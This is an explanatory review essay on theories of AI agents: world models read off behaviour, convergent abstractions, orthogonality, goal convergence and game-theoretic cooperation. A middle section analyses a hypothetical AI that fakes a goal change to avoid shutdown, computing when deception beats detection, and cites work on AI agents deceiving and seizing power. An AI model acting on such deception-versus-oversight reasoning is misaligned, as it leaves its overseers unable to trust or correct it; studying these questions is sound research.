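Shah objects that we can't use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to predict how such systems will behave, because we can describe any behaviour as maximizing some utility function. Even the agent that pays $3 to end up where it began is maximizing utility if it values that exact series of trades. We can make predictions from the theorem only if we restrict what the agent's utility can depend on, for example to where the plant ends up and how much money is left. Krueger accepts a version of this point, noting that a contrived utility function can describe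 an agent that simply follows moral rules.

### What an adaptable agent must know about causes

Theorems of this kind also don't show what an agent knows. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that we could fit a utility function and a set of beliefs to an agent that acts at random, but it wouldn't follow that the agent had learned anything about its surroundings. In the earlier *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked, without assuming anything about how an agent thinks, what it must know if it keeps acting well when its surroundings change.

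Suppose an agent has to warn swimmers when a river is polluted. Waste from a factory pollutes the river, and the pollution kills fish, so dead fish are a good sign of pollution. Clearing away the dead fish would leave the water just as dirty, while closing the factory would make it clean. To warn swimmers correctly in both cases, the agent has to know which causes which, not just that waste, pollution and dead fish tend to occur together.

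Richens and Everitt proved that, for almost all tasks of a certain kind, we can recover the causes and their probabilities from the agent's choices. We tell the agent that a change happens with some probability, and vary that probability to find where its decision flips. In the river example, the agent scores 1 for a correct call and 0 for a wrong one, so it warns swimmers whenever pollution is more likely than not. Pollution normally has probability p. We tell the agent that somebody has purified the water with probability q, which lowers the probability of pollution to (1 − q)p. If the agent stops warning people when q passes 0.375, then 0.625 × p = 0.5, so p is 0.8. If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best, the recovered model is slightly inaccurate and may miss weak causal links.

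The theorem covers only tasks where the agent's decision does not affect the parts of the world that determine how well the decision turns out. Warning swimmers qualifies, because a warning doesn't change how clean the water is, but most of what the river agent does would not. The recovered model also includes only the things that influence the agent's utility. An agent that cares only about making paperclips in a factory far from any river doesn't need to know what kills fish. Agents with different goals therefore have to share, at most, the part of a causal model that matters to both.

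### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

The theorem of Richens and colleagues does cover agents that change their environment. The environment is a Markov decision process, as in the theorems about power, but without rewards. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal, such as visiting one state and then another. The goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest such sequence. The agent is competent if, for every goal up to depth n, it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. It need not obey any axioms of rationality.

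To recover the model, we give the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two ways. Suppose a pump starts with probability 0.7 each time the agent presses a button. The agent must press it ten times, and its first move commits it to betting either that the pump will start at most k times or that it will start more than k times. The chance of at most six starts is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%, so a good agent will bet on "more than k" when k is 6 and on "at most k" when k is 7. Someone who saw only these first moves could work out that the pump starts about 70% of the time.

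If P is a true transition probability and P̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 for an agent that handles goals up to depth 11, and at most 0.07 for depth 101. An agent that fails to achieve most goals must still have an accurate model if it achieves a fixed fraction of what is possible over long enough sequences, though that model can be badly wrong about rare events.

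No such procedure can work for agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for all immediate goals but whose choices are compatible with any transition probability between 0 and 1. If designers can keep a system as short-sighted as Krueger suggests, the theorem gives no reason to think that it has a world model.

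The experiment used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every trained agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and more accurate for agents that could handle deeper goals.

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also starts with agents that fail at some goals. It proves that if an imperfect agent always makes the same move in the same state for a given goal, no fixed limit on its failure rate below 100% holds for goals of every depth. Its guarantee of an accurate model therefore covers only particular transitions, where the agent does well on goals that depend on that transition alone. In the paper's example of web tasks, success often depends on a single step such as logging in. Two shopping agents could both log in and pay without trouble while having different and mistaken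 ideas about the rest of the site.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their surroundings. It applies even to an agent that can't tell any state from any other, which looks too strong. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states of the world, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. The goals also have no deadline, so the agent can do as well as possible by choosing the better bet at the start and then wandering at random. If we stated the goals in terms of what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world, and penalizing delay might make the theorem false. The result therefore depends on the goals we set as well as on how capable the agent is.

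Richens and colleagues also caution that their theorem shows only that an agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model. The agent may not use that information to plan, and the theorem does not specify how the agent stores it. One agent might have a table of probabilities and another a large set of habits, and an observer could recover the same model from both.

### Natural and convergent abstractions

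An agent can't keep track of every molecule in a river, so it needs abstractions, summaries that leave out most of the detail. The researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world makes some summaries much better than others, so a wide range of minds will find the same ones. The usual example is a gas. Its effects on distant things depend on a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure, and hardly at all on the motion of any one molecule. An alien physicist who wanted to predict those effects would presumably come up with the concept of temperature too.

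*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, accepts that different minds often arrive at the same abstractions. But if the minds agree because they face similar pressures, their agreement alone doesn't show that the abstractions are features of the world, and it can end when the pressures or the learners change.

The most general pressure is to save computation, because computing uses resources in any physical mind. A complete description of an apple would need about 10²⁵ numbers, but a few for its position and momentum are often enough. Arithmetic also saves effort, because someone who knows that 3 + 2 = 5 need not learn it separately for apples, sheep and coins. The essay therefore predicts that concepts such as number and solid object will be very widespread.

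Agents share other concepts only if they have more in common. Humans think mainly in terms of things about a metre across and events that last about a second, and a much smaller or slower creature might not. An agent that relies on sonar or smell will learn some categories that differ from those learned by an agent that relies on sight. Systems that learn from human text also share that text as an environment, and they can learn concepts from it, such as money and promises, that they would not learn from physics alone.

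One reader objected that convergence is too weak to be interesting if it requires agents to share more than the need to predict well and save resources. Another doubted that there is any objective way to group things, because colours that lie close together in one coding system can lie far apart in another. A defender of natural abstractions replied with a plot of dots that came from two sources. Warping the plot left no visible clusters, but the simplest description of the dots still referred to two sources. This shows that a concept can survive a change of coding, but not that all learners would find it.

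The design of the learner also matters. Ordinary image classifiers agree with people about photographs of apples, but a barely visible change to the picture can make them label an apple a toaster. The essay describes work by Fort and colleagues, who trained classifiers on several resolutions of each picture at once. These classifiers mistook a cloud for a mountain only after changes that made sense to people, such as a dark outline that made the white of the cloud look like snow. The ordinary classifiers had learned an abstraction that matched the human one on natural photographs but not on other images.

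### Comparing networks trained on pictures and on text

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks with different data and training objectives are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows. The paper suggests that networks converge because fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better at finding the best one, and networks tend toward simple solutions.

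A network represents each input as a list of numbers, and the lists from two networks aren't directly comparable. Huh and colleagues therefore compared which inputs each network treats as similar. They took captioned pictures from Wikipedia, gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. An item scores 0.2 if two of its ten neighbours are the same in both models. The overall score is the average over all items, so 1 means complete agreement.

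Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher on similarity to vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks were more alike, while weak models each differed in their own way, as weak chess engines do. The highest score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16, but random choice among the 1,024 items would give about 0.01, so the agreement was not due to chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap from a perfect score was noise or a major difference.

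They also give a proof for an idealised world, where each way of observing an event preserves all the information in it. Real pictures and sentences don't do this. A description of a solar eclipse leaves out much of what a witness sees, and it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech".

*Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) objects that most of the evidence for the hypothesis is observational and concerns only coarse similarity. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by adding more pictures and captions. In a small collection, two models may match a car to the same neighbour because there is only one other car. In a large one, the vision model can match it to a car in the same pose, while the language model matches it to a caption about the same make. As the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, the agreement score for one pair of vision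 and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours, instead of the nearest ten, agreement between vision and language stayed stable, so the models' representations match on broad categories but not on fine detail.

Longer captions, which give the language model more information, narrowed the gap at first, but agreement stopped rising at about 100 to 250 words. On a measure that compares how two models rank all pairs of items by similarity, agreement between vision and language models reached only 51–58% of the agreement between vision models. The figure was 83–92% on centered kernel alignment, which mostly reflects coarse structure.

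Huh and colleagues' trend may not have continued either. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models with higher scores on reasoning tests no longer agreed more closely with vision models, although the trend partly held when models were scored on predicting text. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend does persist for newer models when the captions are clean and informative. The two retests give different results on the trend, but in both, language and vision models agree much less with each other than models of the same kind do.

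A network's depth and width can also affect its similarity score with another network, and picking the best match among many pairs of layers raises the score. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) therefore compares the score for each of its 204 pairs of models with the scores it gets after shuffling the matches between pictures and captions 500 times. According to Koepke and colleagues, an earlier correction for network size removed most of the evidence that representations converge as a whole, but left the agreement about which items are nearest neighbours. They argue that this remaining agreement is coarse, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection.

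*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) offers an explanation for the partial agreement. It proves that two networks that learn from pairs of related examples will arrive at the same representation, up to a rotation, even if they learn from different media, as long as their pairs relate the same states of the same world. Predicting the next word is a different kind of training, and an inefficient way to reach this agreement. A text model with 109 million parameters, trained by a different method, matched vision models better than language models 660 times its size. If this explanation is right, making models larger will not necessarily make them converge, because the training method matters too.

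The agreement that remains is weak evidence for a single model of reality. People chose what to photograph and wrote the captions, and developers train vision and language models on overlapping material from the internet. Koepke and colleagues say this overlap should produce agreement about broad categories. These shared origins could therefore explain a good part of what Huh and colleagues found.

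### The same map and different destinations

Agents that agreed completely about the world could still have different goals. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with an accurate world model can use it to find a good policy for any well-defined objective. The river agent and the paperclip agent might have identical models of how the river flows, but one would use its model to keep the river clean and the other to cool steel.

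The same holds for moral concepts. A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that people have the concepts of egoism and altruism even though they are neither wholly selfish nor wholly altruistic. An agent uses concepts to sort the world, but what it does depends on its motives.

A shared concept would still make it easier to give an agent a particular goal. If an AI system already had the human concept of a clean river, its developers would only have to get the system to pursue it. That may be difficult, but it is a smaller task than also having to define cleanliness from scratch.

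How much this helps depends on how closely the concepts agree. The essay applies the example of the apple and the toaster to goodness. A system's concept of good might match ours in every ordinary case but differ in unusual ones, and a system that pursued it hard enough might find those cases. If goodness is a natural abstraction, training on human data may lead a capable learner close enough to it. But if learners converge on it only under narrow conditions, developers could test the system on thousands of familiar examples without noticing that its concept of good differed from ours.

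## The case that final goals are drawn together as well

Some writers think that capable agents' final goals would become more alike, even though an AI system that has the human concept of goodness may still not want to be good. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes the possibilities using an idea he credits to the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which an agent's final goal is a point that may move over time. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the point can settle almost anywhere. If every intelligent agent had to accept one true morality, it could settle in only one place. There could also be a moderate number of resting places, each with its own basin of starting points that lead to it, and developers would then have to start a system in the right basin.

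Agents' final goals might converge because the agents discover moral truths, or because they gain something by changing what they want. Even if no agent changed its goals, competition could leave only those with similar goals by eliminating the rest.

### Moral truths that motivate

Häggström's *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018) discusses four challenges to Omohundro's and Bostrom's views, one of which concerns moral truth. The argument depends on three premises: some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them (moral realism), a sufficiently intelligent agent can find out which ones are true, and an agent that knows what is right is moved to do it (moral internalism). If all three are correct, the paperclip agent would eventually learn that it is wrong to turn people into paperclips, and would stop wanting to.

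Häggström calls this combination a tall order and doubts it, but he doesn't rule it out. Its parts have many supporters. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey of philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality. About 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower.

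The philosophers Müller and Cannon, whom Häggström is answering, give a shorter argument. They say that a superintelligence outdoes humans in virtually every domain, and ethics is a domain, so it should see that paperclips are not worth pursuing above all else. Häggström replies that being able to consider a claim doesn't imply being able to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent agent can consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but it is less likely to conclude that the claim is true. To a machine that only wants to win at Go, "better" means "more games won", so it would reject the claim that keeping a promise is better, other things being equal. If "better" means something else, such as obeying the Ten Commandments, the machine could accept the claim and still ask why it should care.

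Dung makes the same point about goals and abilities. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still want only paperclips. Internalists deny that anyone can sincerely judge an act wrong and be entirely unmoved, but they usually agree that a person could be an expert in moral philosophy, give excellent advice and have no motivation to follow it. They say such a person is not making real moral judgements. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, they would conclude only that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

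This reply is strong because an internalist who wants to predict good behaviour would have to add that high intelligence brings the kind of judgement that motivates, which is the point in dispute. Many internalists also hold a weaker view, that moral judgement moves only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or that other desires can outweigh it. *General purpose intelligence*, an essay defending the orthogonality thesis, notes that Bostrom did not rely on the Humean theory of motivation, which says that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire. He thought that even if they could, a strong enough desire for paperclips might override them.

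The defence of orthogonality also has a weakness. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip agent couldn't come to see that preserving ecosystems is a worthier goal. Häggström answered that if an agent did so, its final goal must always have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, rather than simply to make paperclips. He now admits that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal like making paperclips.

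Evidence from real learners is mixed. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung quotes, suggests that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other, and he cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, an amoral superintelligence is possible but unlikely to arise by default. Dung responds that in reinforcement learning, developers can train a system to be highly skilled at earning almost any reward, even a pointless one. Some game-playing systems have circled indefinitely because doing so earned points. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn the full range of real-world skills from such a variety of rewards.

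Agents that converged on moral truth might still be dangerous. Bostrom considered the possibility that morality requires maximising pleasure. A superintelligence that obeyed this morality would have reason to convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. He suggested setting aside the Milky Way for humans and other animals as a compromise.

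### Intelligence that bends a goal without fixing it

The other three challenges Häggström discusses don't depend on there being moral truths. One concerns goals that refer to the agent itself, such as wanting to be stupid. Another is that human motives are messy. People try out one life goal after another, and it is debatable whether they have final goals at all. The third, from the physicist Max Tegmark, concerns goals that stop making sense as an agent learns what the world is made of. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, give the example of an AI system that wants as many souls as possible to go to heaven and then discovers that there is no heaven. Häggström considers all four challenges far from conclusive.

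New concepts could also bring different goals together. In an example from *Science-informed normativity* (2022), an egoist cares only about his own pleasure and a utilitarian cares about everyone's. Both come to accept Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree, so the egoist no longer believes in a single future self whose pleasure he could promote. If he then cares about future people according to how closely they are connected to him, he may move towards the utilitarian. But he could instead care only about his pleasure today, which would move him further away.

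Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* treats such changes as normal. She mainly argues against Yudkowsky's strong version of orthogonality, which holds that giving an intelligent agent a particular goal adds no difficulty beyond working out how to pursue it. She argues that values and beliefs don't separate neatly, so an agent that improves its beliefs will usually change its values too, though not towards any single end point. She suggests that paperclips are a natural thing to want at about human-level intelligence, and become less natural as an agent's picture of the world moves away from everyday objects. She knows of no satisfactory way to translate an old goal into new concepts.

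One of Taylor's arguments uses the formula for expected utility. Suppose one river agent thinks a drought is twice as likely as a flood and cares equally about both. Another thinks they are equally likely but cares twice as much about droughts. When each agent multiplies probability by utility, droughts get twice the weight of floods, so the two agents always act alike. The same behaviour therefore fits different combinations of beliefs and values. Taylor reasons that if beliefs change with intelligence, it is doubtful that values stay fixed. She considers this one of her weaker arguments. An agent could have a definite goal even if nobody could identify it from behaviour alone.

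She also appeals to logical induction, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it proves theorems. The procedure can end up giving almost any probability to a statement that can be neither proved nor disproved, but it makes its probabilities more consistent with one another. If value judgements behave like such statements, more thought would make each agent's values more consistent but still leave agents with different values.

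Other parts of her case are more doubtful. She thinks intelligent agents tend towards maximising expected utility because others could exploit them otherwise, which is the argument that Thornley and Bales reject. She also observes that people who have thought longer about certain puzzles are more likely to accept surprising conclusions, such as that a perfect copy of your brain in a computer would be conscious. This may show that reflection changes values in a consistent direction. But people who think about these puzzles often read the same authors, which could explain some of their agreement.

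Taylor compares influencing the future to steering a boat in a current, where it's a mistake either to ignore the current or to drift with it. She guesses that goals are only roughly three degrees away from complete convergence, though she admits it is unclear what the angle measures. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai argued that aligning AI with human values matters as much as ever unless all superintelligences end up with the same values. That seems right, since even a small difference between final goals could determine whether humans have a place in the future.

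### Rewriting a goal to win trust

Miller and colleagues accept the usual argument for goal preservation, unlike Southan, Ward and Semler. But they think an agent living among others will sometimes find that changing its goal serves the goal it already has, which is a reason for change that has nothing to do with truth.

In their story, a paperclip agent raises its intelligence to roughly the human level. Its programmers worry that it will one day turn them into paperclips and ask what it can do to reassure them. It could promise to look after them, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it no longer feared being switched off, and they would probably realise this. So it rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and its programmers' desires. Later it sees that everyone else still has reason to fear it, so it changes the weights to one-third each for paperclips, its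 programmers' welfare and the flourishing of humanity.

Some invented numbers show when this would pay. Suppose the agent could make 100 tonnes of paperclips if people left it running. With its old goal it has a 10% chance of that, so it expects 10 tonnes. With the new goal its chance is 90%, but it spends only a third of its effort on paperclips:

0.9 × 100/3 = 30 tonnes

Judged by the old goal, the rewrite is worth giving up two-thirds of the agent's output whenever it more than triples the agent's chance of survival.

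Keeping the old goal and just behaving as the rewritten agent would doesn't work when other agents respond to the goal itself. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI system that can read the paperclip agent's code and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the agent refuses, the other system will destroy it and every paperclip in reach. If it obeys, the other system will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the agent adopts the new goal.

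The agent's choice also depends on its theory of rational decision. According to Häggström, the agent obeys under both classical theories, causal and evidential decision theory. It apparently would not obey under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial approach designed to make agents immune to this kind of blackmail. Miller and colleagues consider a different defence, in which an agent rewrites its goal so that it would hate giving in, and makes sure potential blackmailers know this.

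### Whether the agent has to mean it

The others must be able to see at least part of the change, or they have no reason to treat the agent differently. The agent could show them its code, or a group of AI systems could let a program inspect them and reveal only their goals. Even an agent that hid its code would probably reveal some of its goals through its actions.

Deception would be better still if it worked. In the numerical example, an agent that kept its old goal but convinced everyone that it had changed would expect 90 tonnes, compared with 30 from a real change. If people catch it with probability c and then switch it off, it expects 90 × (1 − c) tonnes, so pretending is worse than changing only if c is above 2/3. In the story, the agent decides against pretending because the risk of getting caught is too high at its current level of intelligence. A more intelligent agent might lower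 that risk. Without reliable inspection, then, the argument supports convergence on appearing trustworthy better than convergence in final goals.

The change need not be irreversible, but it is worth less if the agent can undo it. An agent could genuinely change its goal and also hide a program that would later restore the old one. The rewritten agent would not want its old goal restored, so it would spend resources searching for such a program. Other agents would also know about the danger and trust it less.

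Permanent goal changes carry a different risk. In another example, a paperclip agent and a thumbtack agent form an alliance, and each rewrites its goal to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks are worth more than the lost paperclips, so they agree. The former paperclip agent now wants a universe without paperclips, though it accepted both rewrites voluntarily. It could have protected itself by including in the first rewrite a rule against any later change that would be a loss under its original goal. But a partner has less reason to trust an agent that makes its new goal easy to erase.

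Rewriting does not always bring goals together, either. A paperclip agent that expected to meet enemies could make itself hate green paperclips, so that its enemies would produce them to hurt it. This would serve its original goal but leave it with a new goal unlike any other agent's. An agent much more powerful than everyone around it would have little reason to rewrite its goal. Miller and colleagues therefore conclude that some combinations of intelligence and goals would not last in some environments, though they could exist in others.

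### Competition between goals

In the harshest environments considered, many agents compete for scarce resources with the same technology. Any agent slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies, and the agents cannot agree to limit the competition. Each agent's goal gives a weight p to influencing others, for instance by being a loyal ally, and 1 − p to everything else it wants. If a higher p brings in more resources, the survivors will be those with p close to 1. All the agents would prefer an agreement to keep p lower, but each could gain by secretly breaking it.

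These survivors might end up with nearly the same final goal, though Miller and colleagues stress that they might not. For example, if aggressive agents do very well against passive ones but ruin each other, each kind has the advantage when it is rare, so both survive. The best goal near a black hole might also differ from the best goal in the empty space between galaxies.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks expects selection to act on AI systems under more familiar conditions. He argues that competition among companies and among militaries will favour AI agents that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. However, agents with many different final goals could behave in these ways. To reach a conclusion about final goals, we need a reason why an agent that wants growth for its own sake would beat one that wants growth in order to make paperclips.

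In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) looks for such a reason. He imagines agents that have "locust-like" values and want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. The standard reply, which he traces to an essay by Paul Christiano, is the strategy-stealing assumption that an agent with any other goal can copy whatever the locusts do to gain resources, then use the resources for its own purposes later.

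Suppose three agents start with equal resources, which grow by 2% a year if the owner reinvests all the gains. A locust reinvests everything. An impatient paperclip agent spends half of each year's gain on paperclips, so its resources grow by only 1%. After 500 years the locust has about 138 times as much. But a patient paperclip agent, which also reinvests everything, has as much as the locust, so selection works against impatience rather than against the desire for paperclips.

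However, the patient agent must eventually reach a time when it can stop reinvesting and pursue its final goal. If the competition never ends, that may never be safe. The agent would then go on acting like a locust for as long as it exists, and its final goal would survive without making any difference to the world.

Carlsmith thinks the assumption may fail in more direct ways too. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. The paperclip agent can't copy that without destroying the material it wanted for paperclips. It could make a deal with most rivals, since they would also prefer not to waste galaxies, but a locust likes burning them and would gain nothing from a deal. Carlsmith doesn't claim to know how much this matters. It depends partly on whether defence is easier than attack in space, which would let slower agents keep what they had already taken.

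Some goals also can't be postponed. The river agent would fail if it let the river die while it spent 500 years building up resources. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that must protect frail biological humans throughout the contest. An agent is also at a disadvantage if it refuses to lie or steal, or if it spends effort ensuring that its successors share its values. The patience reply therefore works well for goals like paperclips, but much less well for many of the things people care about.

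Even so, competition might not lead to a single winner. Carlsmith points out that A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. The winner can also depend on the setting, as when a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that selection favors agents that value intelligence for its own sake. An agent whose final goal is to make paperclips has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes, and it has to resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips. Rivals without these burdens would have an advantage. The essay grants that a paperclip agent could do science for the sake of paperclips, so the argument depends on how large the burdens are. The essay gives no estimate, and they may be trivial for an agent that can rebuild planets.

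One reader of the essay doubted that selection favours intelligence so consistently, since ants are enormously successful and programs that are small and quickly copied might be too. The reply was that humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

If one agent defeats all its rivals early, selection stops acting on goals, and the winner's goal might still be an accident of its training. The essay accepts that this possibility is the decisive issue. It answers that a sole ruler would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and watch for new threats, all of which require intelligence. But an agent whose final goal is to make paperclips could do all of this as a means to that goal.

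## Why agents with different goals would fight or cooperate

Unless one agent defeats its rivals early, several capable agents will have to draw on the same resources. In a dry year, the paperclip agent and the theorem agent both want the river's water for cooling. The water would serve either agent's goal, but whether an agent should seize it, share it or give way depends on what the other does.

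### Hawks and doves

Animals of the same species usually compete without seriously injuring each other. Biologists often explained this restraint as a benefit to the species, but Maynard Smith and Price (1973) used game theory and computer simulations in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* to show that it also benefits the individual.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes the two strategies in the Hawk–Dove game. A hawk attacks and stops only when it is injured or its opponent backs down. A dove retreats as soon as its opponent attacks. Two doves share the prize equally.

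Suppose winning the prize adds 2 to an agent's payoff and an injury subtracts 4. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win or be injured, so its average payoff is −1. The table gives the average payoff to the agent on the left.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

If a fraction h of the population are hawks, a hawk averages −h + 2(1 − h), or 2 − 3h, and a dove averages 1 − h. The two are equal when h is 1/2. With 60% hawks, a hawk averages 0.2 and a dove 0.4, so doves spread. With 40% hawks, a hawk averages 0.8 and a dove 0.6, so hawks spread. The population therefore returns to half and half from either side. In general, the stable share of hawks is the value of the prize divided by the cost of an injury.

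Biologists call this frequency dependence, because the success of a strategy depends on how common it is. All these agents want the same prize and have the same abilities, yet they don't settle on one way of getting it. The result is also wasteful, since everyone averages 0.5, while a population of only doves would average 1. But an all-dove population can't last, because the first hawk to appear would get 2 every time.

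The agents do converge if fighting does little enough harm. If an injury reduces an agent's payoff by 1, a hawk that meets another hawk averages 0.5, while a dove that meets a hawk gets 0. Attacking is then better against both hawks and doves, so hawks take over the whole population.

*The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) added a difference between the contestants. One animal discovers the prize, the other arrives late, and both know which is which. A stable rule is that the discoverer fights and the latecomer retreats. Nobody gets hurt, and an animal that is the discoverer half the time averages a payoff of 1. A hawk in this population would average only 0.5, because it would get into a fight whenever it came late. However, the opposite rule, in which the discoverer retreats, is equally stable if being first brings no other advantage. Fights return if the animals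 are sometimes unsure who came first.

A population's history can determine which stable outcome it reaches, as it did on a rugged fitness landscape. In one stable population that Maynard Smith and Parker describe, animals display peacefully but fight back when attacked. Another mixes hawks with "bullies", which attack but run away from any opponent that fights back. Which one evolves depends on how the animals' ancestors behaved.

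### When the same agents meet every year

In the hawk-dove game, agents meet strangers and remember nothing, but agents that share a river meet repeatedly. Suppose the paperclip agent and the theorem agent each choose every year whether to draw a modest amount of water or pump as much as they can. If both draw a modest amount, each gets 3. If both overpump, each gets 1. If only one overpumps, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

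This is a prisoner's dilemma. In any single year, an agent does better by overpumping whatever the other does, although both would prefer the payoff of 3 each gets when both hold back to the 1 each gets when both overpump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that when agents meet at random and successful strategies spread, cooperators become steadily rarer.

Repetition allows each agent to punish the other. Suppose both draw modestly until one of them overpumps, after which the other overpumps for ever. Let γ be the discount rate, so that next year's water counts γ times as much as this year's. Keeping to the agreement is worth 3 + 3γ + 3γ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − γ). An agent that cheats gets 5 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cheating doesn't pay as long as γ is at least 1/2. If T is the payoff for cheating, R the payoff for mutual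 cooperation and P the payoff for mutual overpumping, the condition is:

γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Cooperation is worth 30 and cheating 14 when γ is 0.9, but cooperation is worth 3.75 and cheating 5.25 when γ is 0.2. We can also read γ as the probability that there will be another year. If both agents knew which year was the last, they would overpump in it. Cooperating the year before would then bring no future benefit, so they would overpump in that year too and, by the same reasoning, in every earlier year.

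The agents don't have to share a goal or care about each other, but each must be able to see how much the other has pumped.

Cooperation is only one of the possible outcomes. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern of play in which each averages more than it could guarantee itself. Either agent can guarantee itself 1 by always overpumping. Suppose the paperclip agent overpumps every second year while the theorem agent is always modest. The paperclip agent then averages 4 and the theorem agent 1.5. If γ is 0.9 and any departure from this pattern leads to permanent overpumping, the theorem agent does better by staying modest than by departing from the pattern. Equal sharing is stable too, and so is permanent overpumping, since neither agent gains by being modest alone. Making the agents more patient or better at reasoning doesn't tell us which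 of these outcomes they will reach.

### Two agents in a maze

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, tested how different goals affect agents that share a space. They took POWER, Turner and colleagues' measure of how well an agent could do across many goals, and extended it to two agents. Agent H represents a human, and Agent A represents a powerful AI system.

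Agent H first learns the best policy for each of many randomly drawn reward functions while Agent A moves at random. Harris and Suo then freeze each policy and train Agent A against it, so only Agent A adapts to the other's learned policy. They chose this setup because they expect powerful AI systems to learn much faster than people. An agent's POWER in a given situation is the reward it can expect from then on, averaged over many pairs of reward functions.

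Harris and Suo measured how far the agents' instrumental goals agree by calculating the correlation between the agents' POWER across all situations, where a situation is a pair of positions on a grid. A correlation of 1 means the two agents' POWER rises and falls together perfectly, and a negative correlation means situations good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

On a grid of nine cells, the correlation between the agents' POWER was 1 when their reward functions were identical. Agent H had slightly more POWER when it was in a corner and Agent A was in the centre than when their positions were swapped, because Agent A was better at pursuing their common goal. When the reward functions were independent, the correlation fell to about −0.5, which Harris and Suo call instrumental misalignment by default. The correlation between the agents' rewards had to reach about 0.2 before the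 correlation between their POWER rose to zero, though this figure depends on how Harris and Suo mixed identical and independent goals.

The next experiments used a maze with 31 open cells and kept the agents' goals independent. The experiments varied how far ahead the agents looked and whether both could occupy the same cell.

| Agents | Can share a cell | Cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
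| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Competition persisted in the larger world, but physical obstruction had opposite effects on short-sighted and far-sighted agents. Short-sighted agents in neighbouring cells got in each other's way and both had less POWER, so they shared an interest in keeping apart. A far-sighted Agent A could benefit from obstructing Agent H. Agent A's POWER was highest when Agent H was in a dead-end corridor and Agent A was close enough to block the exit. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as Harris and Suo raised γ above 0.9.

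The agents competed even when they could pass through each other because Harris and Suo made each agent's reward depend on both agents' positions. Agent H might get 0.9 for standing in a corner while Agent A was in the centre, but 0.1 for standing in the same corner after Agent A had moved. If rewards had depended only on an agent's own position, agents that could pass through each other could not have affected each other, and the correlation would have been zero. The experiments are therefore better evidence about agents that want different things from a shared situation, such as a river, than about agents whose goals are merely unrelated.

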